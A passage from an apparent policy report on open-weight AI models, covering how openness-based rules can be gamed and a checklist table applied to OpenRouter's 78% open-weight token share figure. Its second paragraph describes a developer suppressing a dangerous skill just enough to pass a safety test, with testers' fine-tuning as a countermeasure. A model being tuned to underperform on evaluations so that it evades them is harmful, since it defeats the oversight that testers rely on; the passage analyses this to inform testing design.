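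Rules that depend on openness also give developers incentives to publish or withhold their weights. If American open-weight models stay outside pre-release testing, a developer could avoid the tests by publishing its weights, the step that makes later corrections hardest. This incentive is weak while testing is voluntary but would grow if testing became compulsory.

Limits on dangerous skills are harder, but still possible, to game. A developer could suppress a skill just enough to pass a test, and a few days of further training might bring it back. Testers can reduce this problem by fine-tuning a model before they score it. For counts, officials can group derivatives under their base model and set the counting rules before they announce a target. Pairing measures that can be gamed in different ways also helps. For example, publishing 200 copies of a model raises the model count but does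 little to raise the models' total share of use.

### A checklist for any openness figure

The right-hand column applies the checklist to OpenRouter's finding that open-weight models processed 78% of its tokens in late November 2026.

| Question | Answer for the OpenRouter figure |
|---|---|
| What population does it cover? | Text that passes through OpenRouter. It leaves out chatbot subscriptions, direct contracts and models that people run themselves |
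| What test of openness does it use? | Whether the weights are available, not whether the training data is |
| What is the weighting factor? | Tokens, so agents that re-read long files count heavily |
| What date or period does it cover? | One week in late November. The share was 31% a year earlier |
| How uncertain is it? | The token counts are precise, but models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and one popular release can move the share |
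| Who produced it, and with what interest? | OpenRouter, which earns a fee on customers' spending and benefits when developers try many models |
| Could anyone gain by inflating it? | Yes. A developer could offer its model free for a few weeks to climb the rankings |
| What can it not show? | The open share of all AI use, which models are most capable, or whether a dangerous skill has become available to anyone |
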